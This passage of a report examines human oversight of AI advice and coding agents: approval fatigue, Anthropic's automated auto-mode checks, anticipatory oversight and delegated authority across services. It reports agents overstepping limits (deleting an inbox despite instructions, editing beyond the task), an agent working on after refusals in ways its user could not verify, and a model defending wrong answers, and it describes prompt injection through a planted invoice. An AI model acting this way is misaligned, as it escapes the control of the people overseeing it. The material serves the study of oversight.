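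Their objection is reasonable, but many jobs resemble the experiments they criticise. If the clerk pays a fraudster, she may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later. If she wrongly holds a genuine invoice, she will probably hear about it sooner. This feedback could teach her to override the system less often without teaching her to recognise fraud.

Averages can also hide who bears the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites Green and Chen (2019) for the point that human oversight can introduce bias. Suppose a judge overrides low risk scores more often for one group of defendants than for another. The judge's decisions could then be less fair than the scores, even if the judge is trying to correct the scores.

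### A trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI advice can help in practice comes from mammography. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, because they include cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

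There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and it did. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because that interval includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sánchez adds that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by about 44 per cent.

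Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Such overdiagnosis would raise both the number of cancers found and the measured sensitivity. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

The system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The trial therefore tested both advice about each image and a rule that assigned more readers to the riskiest examinations, and its results do not show how much each contributed. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs also did better when the person and the system divided the work, although that finding is exploratory.

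No group in the Swedish trial relied on the AI system alone, so the results can't show that radiologists and the system outperformed the system by itself. But they do suggest that the drop in sensitivity among the ten British readers need not outweigh the system's benefits in practice. The British study deliberately included many cases that the AI system got wrong, which are much rarer in ordinary screening.

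Sánchez suggests that ease of checking explains why AI support succeeds in mammography when GPT-4's help with diagnosis did not. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the invoice example. A clerk gains more from being told "this account number differs from last month's" than "hold this payment", because she can check the first in seconds.

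### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

People who receive the same advice may use it in very different ways. Randazzo and colleagues studied 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. As Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes the study, the consultants received interview notes and business data, could use a GPT-4 tool however they liked, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers recorded their exchanges with the tool and sorted them into three groups:

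- *Centaurs*, 14 per cent of the consultants, kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet.
- *Cyborgs*, 60 per cent, worked with GPT-4 at every stage, dividing up the problem, questioning its answers and asking it to check its own work.
- *Self-automators*, 27 per cent, handed over nearly the whole task. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44 per cent of them submitted its output without changing anything.

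These cyborgs used only software coupling, unlike the astronauts for whom Clynes and Kline coined the word.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that centaurs made the most accurate recommendations. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, both more persuasive than those of self-automators. Some cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its work were convinced by its confident defence of a wrong answer. Asking an adviser to check its own advice is a weak test when the same misunderstanding can produce both the answer and the defence.

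Centaurs deepened their knowledge of business analysis, cyborgs became better at working with AI, and self-automators did neither. The study covered a single exercise, so it can't show whether these effects lasted.

It also does not prove that working as a centaur makes people more accurate. The consultants chose their own styles, so those who became centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. Only 14 per cent of the consultants, about 34 people, became centaurs.

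*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a larger randomised experiment at the same firm, suggests why keeping control of the analysis might have helped. Its task and number of consultants using GPT-4 match those of the smaller study, so the GPT-4 users were probably the same people. The researchers chose a problem that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get wrong unless the user noticed crucial details in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and only 60 per cent of those also trained to prompt it. Yet graders found the answers of both GPT-4 groups more coherent. Newer models might solve this problem, but a manager who judged these memos by how well they read would have put more trust in the groups that were wrong more often.

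### Formal authority and actual control

Every consultant in the study had the same formal authority. GPT-4 could not send a memo to the chief executive, so all 244 consultants were in the loop, and the company would know whom to ask for an explanation. A consultant could therefore have stopped a bad recommendation, but may not have been able to recognise one.

Records of who approved what do little to show who controlled a decision. Candelon and colleagues note that a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts a version refined over many exchanges can look identical in a company's data. Even when a person has authority over the final decision, the machine may make earlier choices. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, but the system's score had already determined whether a second radiologist would look at her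 mammogram.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes an illusion of control that arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. *Don't blame me* gives some idea of when people notice that lack. In its experiment, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone and chose how to resolve ten emergencies, with one, two, four or six actions available. Those with only one action could still reject it, but they felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A system that gives advice usually leaves every option formally open, but a clerk who has ten seconds per invoice and no access to the supplier's records may in effect have only one.

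To measure actual control, an organisation has to know how people respond to good and bad advice separately. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with a system and testing them without it, though he says both ideas still need validation. The rate of disagreement alone can mislead. In the invoice example, the clerk who tosses a coin and the clerk who catches most of the system's errors but overrides it too often disagree with it almost equally often (13 and 12 times), but the first gets 85 invoices right and the second gets 90. The company could tell them apart by finding out later which invoices were fraudulent, or by adding test invoices whose answers it already knows.

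## Approval, monitoring and preset limits

An AI agent, unlike a system that only advises, can do harm by itself. To control one, a person has to approve its actions beforehand, watch it and interrupt, or set limits, before it starts, on what it may do.

Most of the evidence on how people use these controls comes from coding agents, which write software, change files, install programs and run commands. Their makers can record every permission request and every answer. The table describes the position of a developer who uses a coding agent.

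| Control | What she sees | How long she has | What she can change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One proposed action, often as a command | As long as she likes, while the work waits | Whether that action happens | She approves without reading, or can't tell what the command will do |
| Monitoring | Actions and changes as they occur | Until the action takes effect, which may be less than a second | What the agent does next | She looks away, or notices only after the damage |
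| Preset limits | Kinds of action, before any of them happens | As long as she likes | What the agent may do in all later cases | A harmful action falls within the limits, or the limits block useful work and she removes them |

### Approving each action

Developers use agents to save time, which discourages them from considering each request carefully, even though the agent waits for an answer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno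 and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. Researchers use the term *approval fatigue* for when a person faces many requests and stops considering each one.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that developers can reread code later, but the code may not show what else the agent did, such as opening a file of passwords while fixing a bug.

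The 61 per cent includes every careful reviewer who often skipped close review of at least one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about. Skipping close review can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions, so the figure doesn't mean that most careful reviewers behaved recklessly. Approving access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review was the least common habit, but about a fifth of respondents often did it.

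Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that the better-informed developers may instead be watching the agent while it works, but they did not test this.

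Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request is uninformative. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the failures. In 80 of these reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and a developer can't tell from the request what that code will do to her files.

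These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely post about deletions they prevented. Some of the 290 reports also describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone. User review was seldom the only factor. The software that connects the model to the computer contributed to the problem in 218 reports, and the model's mistakes contributed in 168.

Users cannot always tell whether an agent has worked around a refusal. An interviewee in a study by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while fixing a fault. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose that software should let people say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole way of doing the task. For example, a user who refuses to let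 an agent open a password file could say whether it may get the password another way or must avoid anything that needs it.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Like the planning officers' acceptance rate, this figure is consistent with both careful and careless review.

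Suppose a developer answers 200 requests in a day and 2 of them are harmful. If she has a 0.9 chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the other, she catches both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If fatigue reduces her chance to 0.3, that probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. At least one harmful action therefore goes ahead on 19 per cent of days when she is alert and 91 per cent when she is tired.

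At an approval rate of 97 per cent, she approves 194 requests and rejects 6. On average, 1.8 of those 6 are harmful when she is alert and 0.6 when she is tired; the rest are harmless. A flawless reviewer would reject only the 2 harmful requests, for an approval rate of 99 per cent.

It is generous to assume that she misses each request independently, since the same fatigue can make her miss both. If she were perfectly alert on 30 per cent of days and approved everything on the others, she would still catch 30 per cent of harmful requests overall. She would catch both on 30 per cent of days instead of 9 per cent, but miss both on 70 per cent instead of 49 per cent.

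Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. It also notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to say no, but a plan may contain more to object to than a single command, so the contrast doesn't prove they pay less attention to commands. Planting test cases among the commands could settle the question, as it could with the clerk's invoices.

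### Watching and interrupting

A developer who monitors an agent lets it work and intervenes when something looks wrong. She has time to notice if it spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, but may have none if it deletes a folder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. The researcher thought she had an approval gate, but she could only monitor the agent.

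Developers mostly interrupt agents for mistakes that unfold slowly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, mentioned by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers are consistent with the time developers have to react, since they can recognise a wrong direction while there is still work left to redirect.

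Monitoring also becomes tiring. Salerno and colleagues found that 42 per cent of respondents sometimes skipped some or all of the agent's displayed reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. One interviewee said that when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, it is impossible to see what instructions those agents are following.

Usage records suggest that people move from approval towards monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions in February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of the agent's work steps to about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve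 each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

News reports differed over how reassuring this was. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* emphasises that experienced users interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they don't intervene *much* more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience but was still only about one step in eleven.

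The figures are a weak guide to safety. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users discovering the setting. The figures for users who reached 750 sessions also leave out people who abandoned the product earlier after a bad experience. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many harmful actions users missed.

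Making actions reversible can also give a person more time to respond. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, most users whose reaction was known noticed the harm immediately, but 40 per cent of cases with a known outcome involved damage that nobody could fully repair. The researchers therefore built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

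The system's designers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to serve its goal, but they were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before while interrupting the user less. These are the designers' own tests, and they don't measure how carefully real users would carry out the final review.

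Undoing an agent's changes can't reverse every effect, so some actions have to be controlled beforehand. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger, the user can change the password but can't undo the disclosure. The file system therefore still requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files. Similarly, a company that pays the €40,000 invoice may not recover the money once the fraudster has withdrawn it.

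### Setting limits in advance

A preset limit lets a person make one unhurried decision that covers many later actions, so it might protect her better than repeated approval requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for tasks the participant had assigned in the scenario, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

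One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions automatically and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
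|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of their rules postponed the decision until a request arrived. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

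The experiment doesn't explain why people approved more after writing rules. Choosing "ask" may have made them feel they had already taken precautions, but the three designs differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the third group, so assignment was not fully random. The difference between the third group and the automated-review group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

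Excess actions are also not necessarily harmful. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nearly everyone who was asked to approve the call did so, and some may have been glad of the help. But the results show that a person can write her own rules and still leave most of the decisions for later, when she is busy.

In the automated-review group, the model correctly referred all seven excess actions to every participant, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. Better detection of questionable actions had limited value when the final decision still rested with someone inclined to agree.

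A firm rule can also be too loose. Salerno and colleagues describe agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than their users wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it also changed others. Another gave full permission and found that the agent had created extra files and rewritten the project's introductory notes. Neither agent broke a rule, because the users had specified where the agents could work and which tools they could use, but had left the limits of the task mostly unstated. The fraudulent invoice would likewise satisfy a rule that allowed payments of up to €50,000 to established suppliers.

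People may remove a rule that is too strict. Zhong and colleagues found that fixed policies suited agents poorly because nobody could predict which files a task would require. One user switched off an agent's protection against deletion so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Developers may therefore be setting limits largely by habit, even though a mistake in security work usually does more harm than a mistake in documentation.

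Computers also have to translate a rule into operations. Yan built a program that used a language model to decide which tools could spend, send or delete. In a simulation, it missed 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered and blocked 4 per cent that it should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11 per cent but created more unnecessary requests.

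### Anthropic's move from approval to automated checks

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Until then, the software had asked the user to approve each action. Under the new default, *auto mode*, an automated check reviews each action, allowing those that seem safe and blocking those that seem risky. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking the agent's actions, the software returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

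Auto mode lets the agent take most actions without asking for the user's consent each time, although the user can still interrupt the agent or restore manual approval. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic ran or commissioned those tests, and it benefits commercially when customers leave its agents running longer.

In the main experiment, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers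 rejected.

Therefore, 137 commands failed both checks and 110 passed both. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a small gain that would have required testers to answer every request.

The experiment also provides direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's success rate did not change with session length.

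Supporters of the change can add that many users had already given up on manual approval. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check may be no check. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

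The evidence from real sessions is less reliable than the evidence from the experiment. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

The experiment also has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands auto mode blocked, but not how many harmless ones it blocked by mistake. A check could score well by blocking too much, although users would probably then complain.

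A more serious objection is that the experiment compared the automated check with a poor form of approval. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of those that went beyond the task. They read plain descriptions of 18 actions, more than a third of which were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies measured different things, so the 60 and 13.6 per cent figures can't be compared directly. Still, people might do better if they received fewer requests and could see what each action would do. Anthropic's results support replacing a routine that most users no longer follow carefully, but they don't show that an automated check is better than a few well-designed requests about the most dangerous actions.

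Automated checks may also repeat the same mistake across many users. One tired developer may approve a command that another would reject, but if everyone relies on the same check, a harmful action that it misses once may get through wherever it occurs. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to search for such failures. Anthropic then strengthened the check in response, and the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12 per cent to 7 per cent. Those attacks were harder than ordinary use, so the figure doesn't predict how often auto mode fails in practice.

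Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if the user knows the system and has time to think. But the testers missed about five-sixths of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make their review reliable.

### Anticipatory oversight and what nobody can foresee

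In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of control in advance that Baum and Laux had left for later work. Their account is philosophical and includes no experiments. They argue that checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that appears only in a pattern of actions, and that checking continuously defeats the purpose of delegating.

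The head of a research group might use an agent to sort her messages, draft replies and arrange meetings. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, but she might have approved each refusal individually.

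Under anticipatory oversight, she first writes what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It sets out what the agent may and may not do, the purposes behind those permissions, and which considerations the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case. It also specifies when the agent must hand a decision back to her, for example because the stakes are high or the situation is new. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, she examines what it did over the whole period, discovers that she never told it how much student meetings matter, and revises the agenda for the following week.

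Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every harmful action beforehand, and they think a method that required a complete list would fail. They argue that the agenda only has to state what its author can already put into words, in a form she can revise when the agent's behaviour reveals something she left out. They regard this as how practical reasoning normally works, since a good rule can meet an exception that no version of it, however long, would have covered.

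This reply is convincing when harm builds up gradually and somebody can repair it, as when the research leader can meet her students the following week. It is less convincing when the first mistake is irreversible, because a revision protects only against the next one. The company that paid €40,000 to a fraudster could add a rule about changed bank details, but it would already have lost the money.

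General rules about when an agent must hand a decision back to a person cover part of this gap. A company can require its agent to stop whenever a supplier's account number changes, without having foreseen a particular fraud. But the clerk who receives the approval request may approve it as readily as Yan's participants approved theirs after choosing "ask". The rule will work better if it applies rarely and the request shows her the old and new numbers together, and better still if she has to telephone the supplier before she can answer.

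Anticipatory oversight also requires someone to examine the record afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 per cent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the work is demanding and that a person without support will fail at it. They also warn that written agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control if nobody reads the records critically or changes anything as a result. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if existing technology can't make it follow an agenda or can't give its overseer a record she can inspect.

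## Delegated authority across platforms

A company that lets an agent pay its invoices gives it delegated authority, the power to act for the company within certain limits until someone withdraws it. The agent can use that authority across several services in a single task. To pay a €40,000 invoice, for example, it may read a clerk's email, make an entry in the accounting system, pass the job to another company's agent and contact the bank. Each service checks whether the request comes with valid permission, but all of these checks can succeed even when the money goes to a fraudster.

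### How an agent gets into an account

The clerk could give the agent her password, or let it work in a browser where she is already logged in. The mail service would then receive much the same requests from the agent as from her. To end the agent's access, she might have to change her password or log out on every device.

The alternative is an *access token*, a string of characters that a program presents with each request in place of a password. Like a hotel key card, it gives whoever holds it limited access for a limited time. Many online services issue tokens through the OAuth standard, whose widely used version 2.0 dates from 2012. The agent sends the clerk to the mail service's own login page, where she can approve or refuse its request to read her messages. If she approves, the service gives the agent a token, and the agent never receives her password.

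A token has a *scope*, such as reading mail but not sending it, and it usually expires. The agent may hold a longer-lived token that lets it fetch new ones without asking the user again. The user can cancel the agent's access without changing her password.

A scope specifies the kinds of action an agent may take but not the reasons for taking them. A token that lets the agent create payments allows it to pay a fraudster as well as the supplier.

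Zhu and Cai point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that when an agent makes a structured request, the service can authenticate the caller, check the request's form and record it. Enforcing a policy is harder when the agent does the same thing by clicking through pages designed for people.

### The invoice's journey

Suppose the clerk tells her agent to pay this month's supplier invoices. The agent finds the altered invoice in her mail, enters it in the accounting service and hands the payment to another firm's payment agent, which instructs the bank. The table shows what might happen in a typical arrangement.

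| Step | Identity the receiver gets | What the receiver logs | Who can revoke access | Who could notice the new account number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk instructs her agent | Her account with the agent's provider | Her instruction and the agent's steps | The clerk, her employer or the provider | The clerk, if she opens the invoice herself |
| The agent reads her mail | Her mailbox, opened by a registered program | The program's access, perhaps message by message | The clerk or the company's mail administrator | The mail service might flag a forged sender, but it has no record of the supplier's account |
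| The agent enters the invoice | Her user name, sometimes with the program's name | The amount, the bank details and the time of entry | The clerk or the accounting administrator | The accounting service, which holds the old number |
| The agent hands over the payment | The clerk's agent, or only the company's name | The task and its result | The company, by ending its arrangement with the firm | The payment agent, but only if the task includes the old number |
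| The payment agent instructs the bank | The company, acting through the payment firm | The payee, account number, amount and time | The company or the bank | The bank, if it compares the payee's name with the account |

The accounting service is best placed to catch the fraud because it holds both account numbers. But it will do so only if somebody has told it to compare them and stop when they differ.

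The bank doesn't know the supplier's old account number, but it may be able to find out who holds the new account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer payers a check of the payee's name against the account number. If they don't match, the warning goes to whoever submitted the payment, in this case an agent, and it helps only if the agent then stops the payment. Businesses may also opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk.

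Revoking access is also harder than it appears in the table. If the clerk becomes suspicious on Tuesday and cancels the agent's access to her mail, the payment agent still has its task and its own permission at the bank. She would have to act in several places, and she may not know that the payment agent exists. The administrator who can cancel the bank permission may not know about her suspicions.

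The supplier does not appear in the table, although it would recognise the wrong account number at once. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority from the people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything. They argue that these people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. In the invoice example, a simple channel could be an automatic message to the supplier's address on file whenever its bank details change.

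### The protocols between services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a set of rules for exchanging messages that gives AI systems a common way to find and use outside tools and data. The mail and accounting services can each list their tools, such as "search messages" or "create payment", in a form that many agents can use, so a developer does not have to build a separate connection between the clerk's agent and each service. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth.

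Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent find another, send it a task and follow the task's progress. The agents don't need to reveal how they work. The payment firm can therefore offer its agent to customers without exposing its software, but the clerk's company can't see how that agent decides whether a payment looks wrong. Both protocols are now open projects under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

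Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence up to the end of August 2026 and concluded that the two protocols make it easier for systems to work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. A specification can define a message that carries authority, but it can't show that companies have implemented the rules correctly or that the agent at the other end is competent.

Payment mandates address a narrower problem. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised, whereas in Ferreira's scheme it is the authorisation itself. If a shopper is present, she signs the specific basket and its price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs conditions, such as a product and a maximum price. A merchant or payment company can then check that nobody has altered what she signed.

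The protocol was designed mainly for shopping, but the same idea would expose the substitution in the invoice if the clerk signed a specific instruction, such as "pay €40,000 to this supplier at the account we used last month". Signing "pay the attached invoice" would not help, because the fraudster altered the invoice before she signed.

### What a token hides

If the accounting service's log shows only the clerk's user name, an auditor can't tell whether she entered the new account number or her agent did. She may get the blame for the agent's mistake, and a dishonest clerk could change the number herself and blame the agent.

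Identity engineers distinguish *impersonation*, in which a program receives a token that names only the user, from *delegation*, in which the token names both the user and the program acting for her. A 2020 extension to OAuth supports both. A delegation token can also list earlier programs in the chain of delegation, but this list is only informational, and the standard prohibits services from basing access decisions on it.

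Naming the program is an improvement, but it doesn't fully show who decided. The clerk may have approved this payment, approved all payments of this kind or never considered the matter. An auditor also needs a record of any approval and of what the clerk could see when she gave it.

Even a perfectly accurate identity record wouldn't prevent a service from misusing authority it legitimately holds. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a 1988 paper by Norman Hardy. He described a company whose compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote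 the bills even though the customer had no permission to access the file.

An agent can be a confused deputy in the same way. The fraudster has no access to the company's bank account, but he can send a document to an agent that has it. He might change only the account number, so that the agent acts on false information, or he might hide a sentence in the invoice telling the agent to update the supplier's record and skip the usual check. The second method is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as information. In both cases, the token is valid, the agent has the right scope and the log correctly names the clerk.

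Separating an agent's permissions limits the damage. An agent that can read mail but can't create payments could still summarize the invoice badly, but a separate program could compare the invoice's account number with the old one before anything reaches the bank. MCP also guards against one technical form of the problem by forbidding a server to accept a token issued for a different service and pass it on. Without that rule, a server could pass a token that the clerk granted for one purpose to services she never approved.

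### How a chain loses the person

An investigator who starts with the bank's record has to trace the payment back through the payment firm, the accounting service and the mail to the clerk's instruction. Suppose each of the five steps in the table preserves the link to her with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The whole link survives with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

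If each of five independent steps preserves the link to the person 90 per cent of the time, the link is lost in about 41 per cent of cases. Making one step perfect, or removing it, raises the share of cases in which the link survives from about 59 per cent to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Raising all five steps to 0.99 gives about 95 per cent. A company may therefore gain as much by removing the payment agent as by perfecting that agent's logs.

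The 0.9 figure is illustrative, and real failures may not be independent. If every service uses a reference number that the first one assigns, the links may tend to survive or fail together. If they always did, the whole link would survive 90 per cent of the time.

An agent can also pass on the clerk's name but not her instructions. Suppose she told her agent to ask her about any change of bank details. If the agent sends the payment firm only her name, the amount and the account number, the payment agent can identify whom it is paying for but has no record that she wanted to see cases like this one. An investigator could trace the payment to her and wrongly conclude that she had authorised it.

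### Proposed repairs and their costs

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. A service would receive credentials that identify the person and the agent, and record what the person has authorised the agent to do. The accounting service could then check that this agent may act for this clerk, and refuse any action she hasn't authorised. South and colleagues also suggest letting people state permissions in ordinary language and translating them into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can read.

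The proposal's main advantage is that it builds on systems companies already use. However, the services along the chain must check the new credentials, since a bank that accepts the old kind would break the chain at the last step. Permissions can also be mistranslated, as they were in Yan's simulation. And if the permission itself is too broad, the agent could still pay the fraudulent invoice, and a correct credential would only prove that it was allowed to.

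In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues look beyond individual credentials and argue that agents will need shared systems outside themselves, much as secure online shopping depends on shared standards for encrypted connections. Some of these systems would attribute actions, for example by giving each agent an identifier and linking the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Others would shape how agents interact, or help people detect harm through incident reports and undo it by reversing an agent's actions.

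In the invoice example, an identifier would let the bank ask whose agent sent the payment, and an incident report about that agent could warn its other customers. But identifiers can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If the same identifier appears at the clerk's mail service, accounting service and bank, someone who obtains those services' logs can assemble a detailed record of her work. Someone also has to issue the identifiers and verify who is behind them, which could be expensive for small developers and would give the issuer power over who may run an agent.

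An agent that identifies itself is also easier to refuse. A bank could use the identifier to block a faulty agent, but a shop could use it to block a competitor's agent. Developers who expect their agents to be refused have a reason not to adopt identifiers, even if everyone would benefit from being able to trace fraudulent payments.

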